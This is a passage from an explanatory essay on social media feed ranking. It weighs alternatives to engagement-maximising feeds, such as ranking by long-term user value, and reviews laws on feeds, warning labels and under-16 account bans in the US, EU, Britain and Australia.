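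People who spend a fifth less time on Facebook may or may not be worse off. "Digital Addiction" estimates that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, so much of the lost time could be time that users would rather have spent elsewhere, but it could also be time they enjoyed. Meta has a clearer interest in avoiding the change. If its advertising income fell in step with time spent, a compulsory chronological feed would cost Facebook about a fifth of its revenue, whereas the annual payments under Meta's settlement with the states come to less than 1 per cent. The loss would probably be smaller if every platform had to make the same change, because users in the experiment could switch to ranked feeds on TikTok or YouTube.

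The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, argues that platforms have options besides chronological feeds and the present ones. Its *Better Feeds*, written by a group of researchers and technologists, proposes ranking by long-term user value, meaning what people want when they think ahead rather than what they click on impulsively. Platforms could estimate this from surveys, users' stated preferences, or measures of quality that users choose. *Fixing the Feeds* (Cooper and Arnao, 2025) adds that limiting personalisation can make good material harder to find.

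The group wants platforms to publish the weights in their ranking formulas and the targets they use to judge the staff who design them. Adults should have a choice of rankings, and minors should get one designed for long-term value by default. If a platform knows too little about a child to do this, it should show an unpersonalised feed. Platforms should also run permanent holdout experiments, in which some users receive no design changes for at least 12 months, and publish the audited results.

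Long tests matter because a good change can look like a failure at first, as YouTube found when it demoted tabloid-like videos. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms never run a holdout for longer than a quarter. It also gives examples of other approaches: Pinterest surveys users about whether its recommendations are inspiring and relevant, the dating app Hinge asks people how their dates went, and Sparkable, a small non-profit platform, promotes posts that appeal to people who have disagreed about other things.

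These examples show that other objectives are technically possible, but they don't show that a platform the size of Facebook could adopt them without losing money. Hinge has an unusually clear goal, because its users want to find a partner and leave. The Knight-Georgetown Institute itself finds that innovation looks most promising at companies that don't depend on ordinary advertising.

Optimising for long-term value also addresses only some of the alleged harms. It is a sensible response to an internality, such as staying up too late, because users would prefer to stop. It does less about an externality, because someone may sincerely want, after careful thought, a feed full of attacks on the other party. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preferences, hostile posts became less common overall, but mainly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side. To reduce political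 hostility, a platform would have to give weight to the interests of people other than the user, as Sparkable tries to do.

The five alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested give an idea of the trade-offs. On average, people used Facebook for 0.37 minutes a day less and Reddit for 0.2 minutes less, but they used X for 0.32 minutes more. The rise on X is surprising if its own algorithm already maximised the time people spent there. An index of users' experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 SD, slightly more than polarisation improved. But the ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults reduced polarisation without significantly affecting that index, and increased trust in other people. It may be the closest equivalent so far to unleaded petrol, though its benefit was only 0.042 SD.

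### Laws on feeds, warnings and age

American legislators introduced more than 75 bills on algorithm design between 2023 and March 2025, and more than a dozen became law, according to Cooper and Arnao. Few of the main measures in America or elsewhere directly address the engagement objective.

| Measure | What it does | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| New York and California feed laws | Require a parent's consent before under-18s get personalised feeds | Ranking |
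| EU Digital Services Act | Makes large platforms offer a feed that does not use profiling | Ranking, for users who choose it |
| British children's safety codes | Tell platforms to filter harmful posts out of children's feeds | Ranking, according to content |
| Warning-label laws in Minnesota, California and New York | Show users a health warning | Information |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Mainly limits teenagers' hours | Access |
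| Australia's age limit | Stops under-16s from holding accounts | Access |
| The ban on which Britain consulted in 2026 | Would do much the same | Access |

New York and California both passed laws in 2024 against "addictive feeds", which they define by the use of information about the user rather than by the ranking's goal. A platform could therefore apparently show every child in New York the posts with the most likes nationwide, which would still reward engagement, but it would need a parent's permission to rank posts by what that child would value in the long term. Simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues give the definition some support, because personalisation did more to spread extreme articles than the extra reward for likes and shares did. The definition is also easier for a court to apply than a test of an algorithm's purpose.

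Neither law produced quick results. New York's was due to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completed the detailed rules, which were still a draft in September 2025. California's, as passed, at first covered only users whom a company knew to be children, and companies would not have to start estimating ages until 2027. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the California law stand while the case continued, but blocked a requirement to let children's accounts hide like counts. A before-and-after comparison in either state would have shown little about children's health in those years, because companies did not yet have to change many children's feeds.

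The European Union relies more on users' choices. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling, but people have to select it. When X offered both kinds of feed in 2023, about three-quarters of the participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues were using the algorithmic one. The act also requires platforms to describe how their recommendation systems work. Cooper and Arnao complain that platforms disclose little about which data matter most and nothing about how they measure success.

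In February 2026 the European Commission went further and issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommendation system, which it said TikTok should change. This comes closer than the American laws to treating the ranking as an ingredient that regulators can tell a company to change. But TikTok can still contest the finding, which provides no data on whether a redesigned TikTok would be healthier.

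Warning labels don't change the feed itself. Legislators in Minnesota, California and New York passed laws requiring them in 2025. California's version shows children a warning when they first open an app each day and a longer one after three hours of use. Supporters point to cigarettes, and WHO says graphic warnings on packets deter children from starting and lead more smokers to quit. A cigarette packet can show a diseased lung and name the cause, but an accurate label on Instagram would have to say that the app may harm some users and that scientists disagree about how much. WHO also considers taxes the most cost-effective way to reduce tobacco use, and none of the measures in the table makes scrolling more expensive.

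Restrictions on access have a good record with tobacco. KTVU reports that one American adult in 11 smoked in 2025, compared with more than two in five in the mid-1960s. But the decline took sixty years and involved taxes, smoking bans, advertising limits and warnings, so it doesn't show what an age limit alone would achieve.

Australia has gone furthest in restricting access. Since 10 December 2025 its law has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. In January 2026 the government announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than twice the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or out of use. The figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media or whether they felt better.

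An age limit suits the problem that Bursztyn and colleagues identified, because a child misses less when classmates have to leave too. But it also removes any benefits of the apps for children, and it leaves the ranking unchanged for everyone aged 16 or over. Some children will still watch videos without an account, where the platform has less data about them and personalises less.

Britain consulted on a similar limit in 2026. Since July 2025, its online safety regulator, Ofcom, has told platforms to keep harmful material, such as posts promoting self-harm, out of children's recommended feeds. This changes the ranking, but it treats particular content as the source of harm and lets platforms rank everything else for engagement.

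Measuring the effect of a national ban is difficult because it applies to every child under 16 from the same day. Researchers could compare teenagers just under 16 with those just over, who differ little except in what the law allows. If the younger group slept longer and felt better than the older group after the ban, but not before it, the ban would be a plausible cause. The comparison would miss benefits that reach both groups, for instance if 16-year-olds also used the apps less because their younger friends had left. It also could not isolate the effect of the ranking, since the younger group would have lost the entire app.
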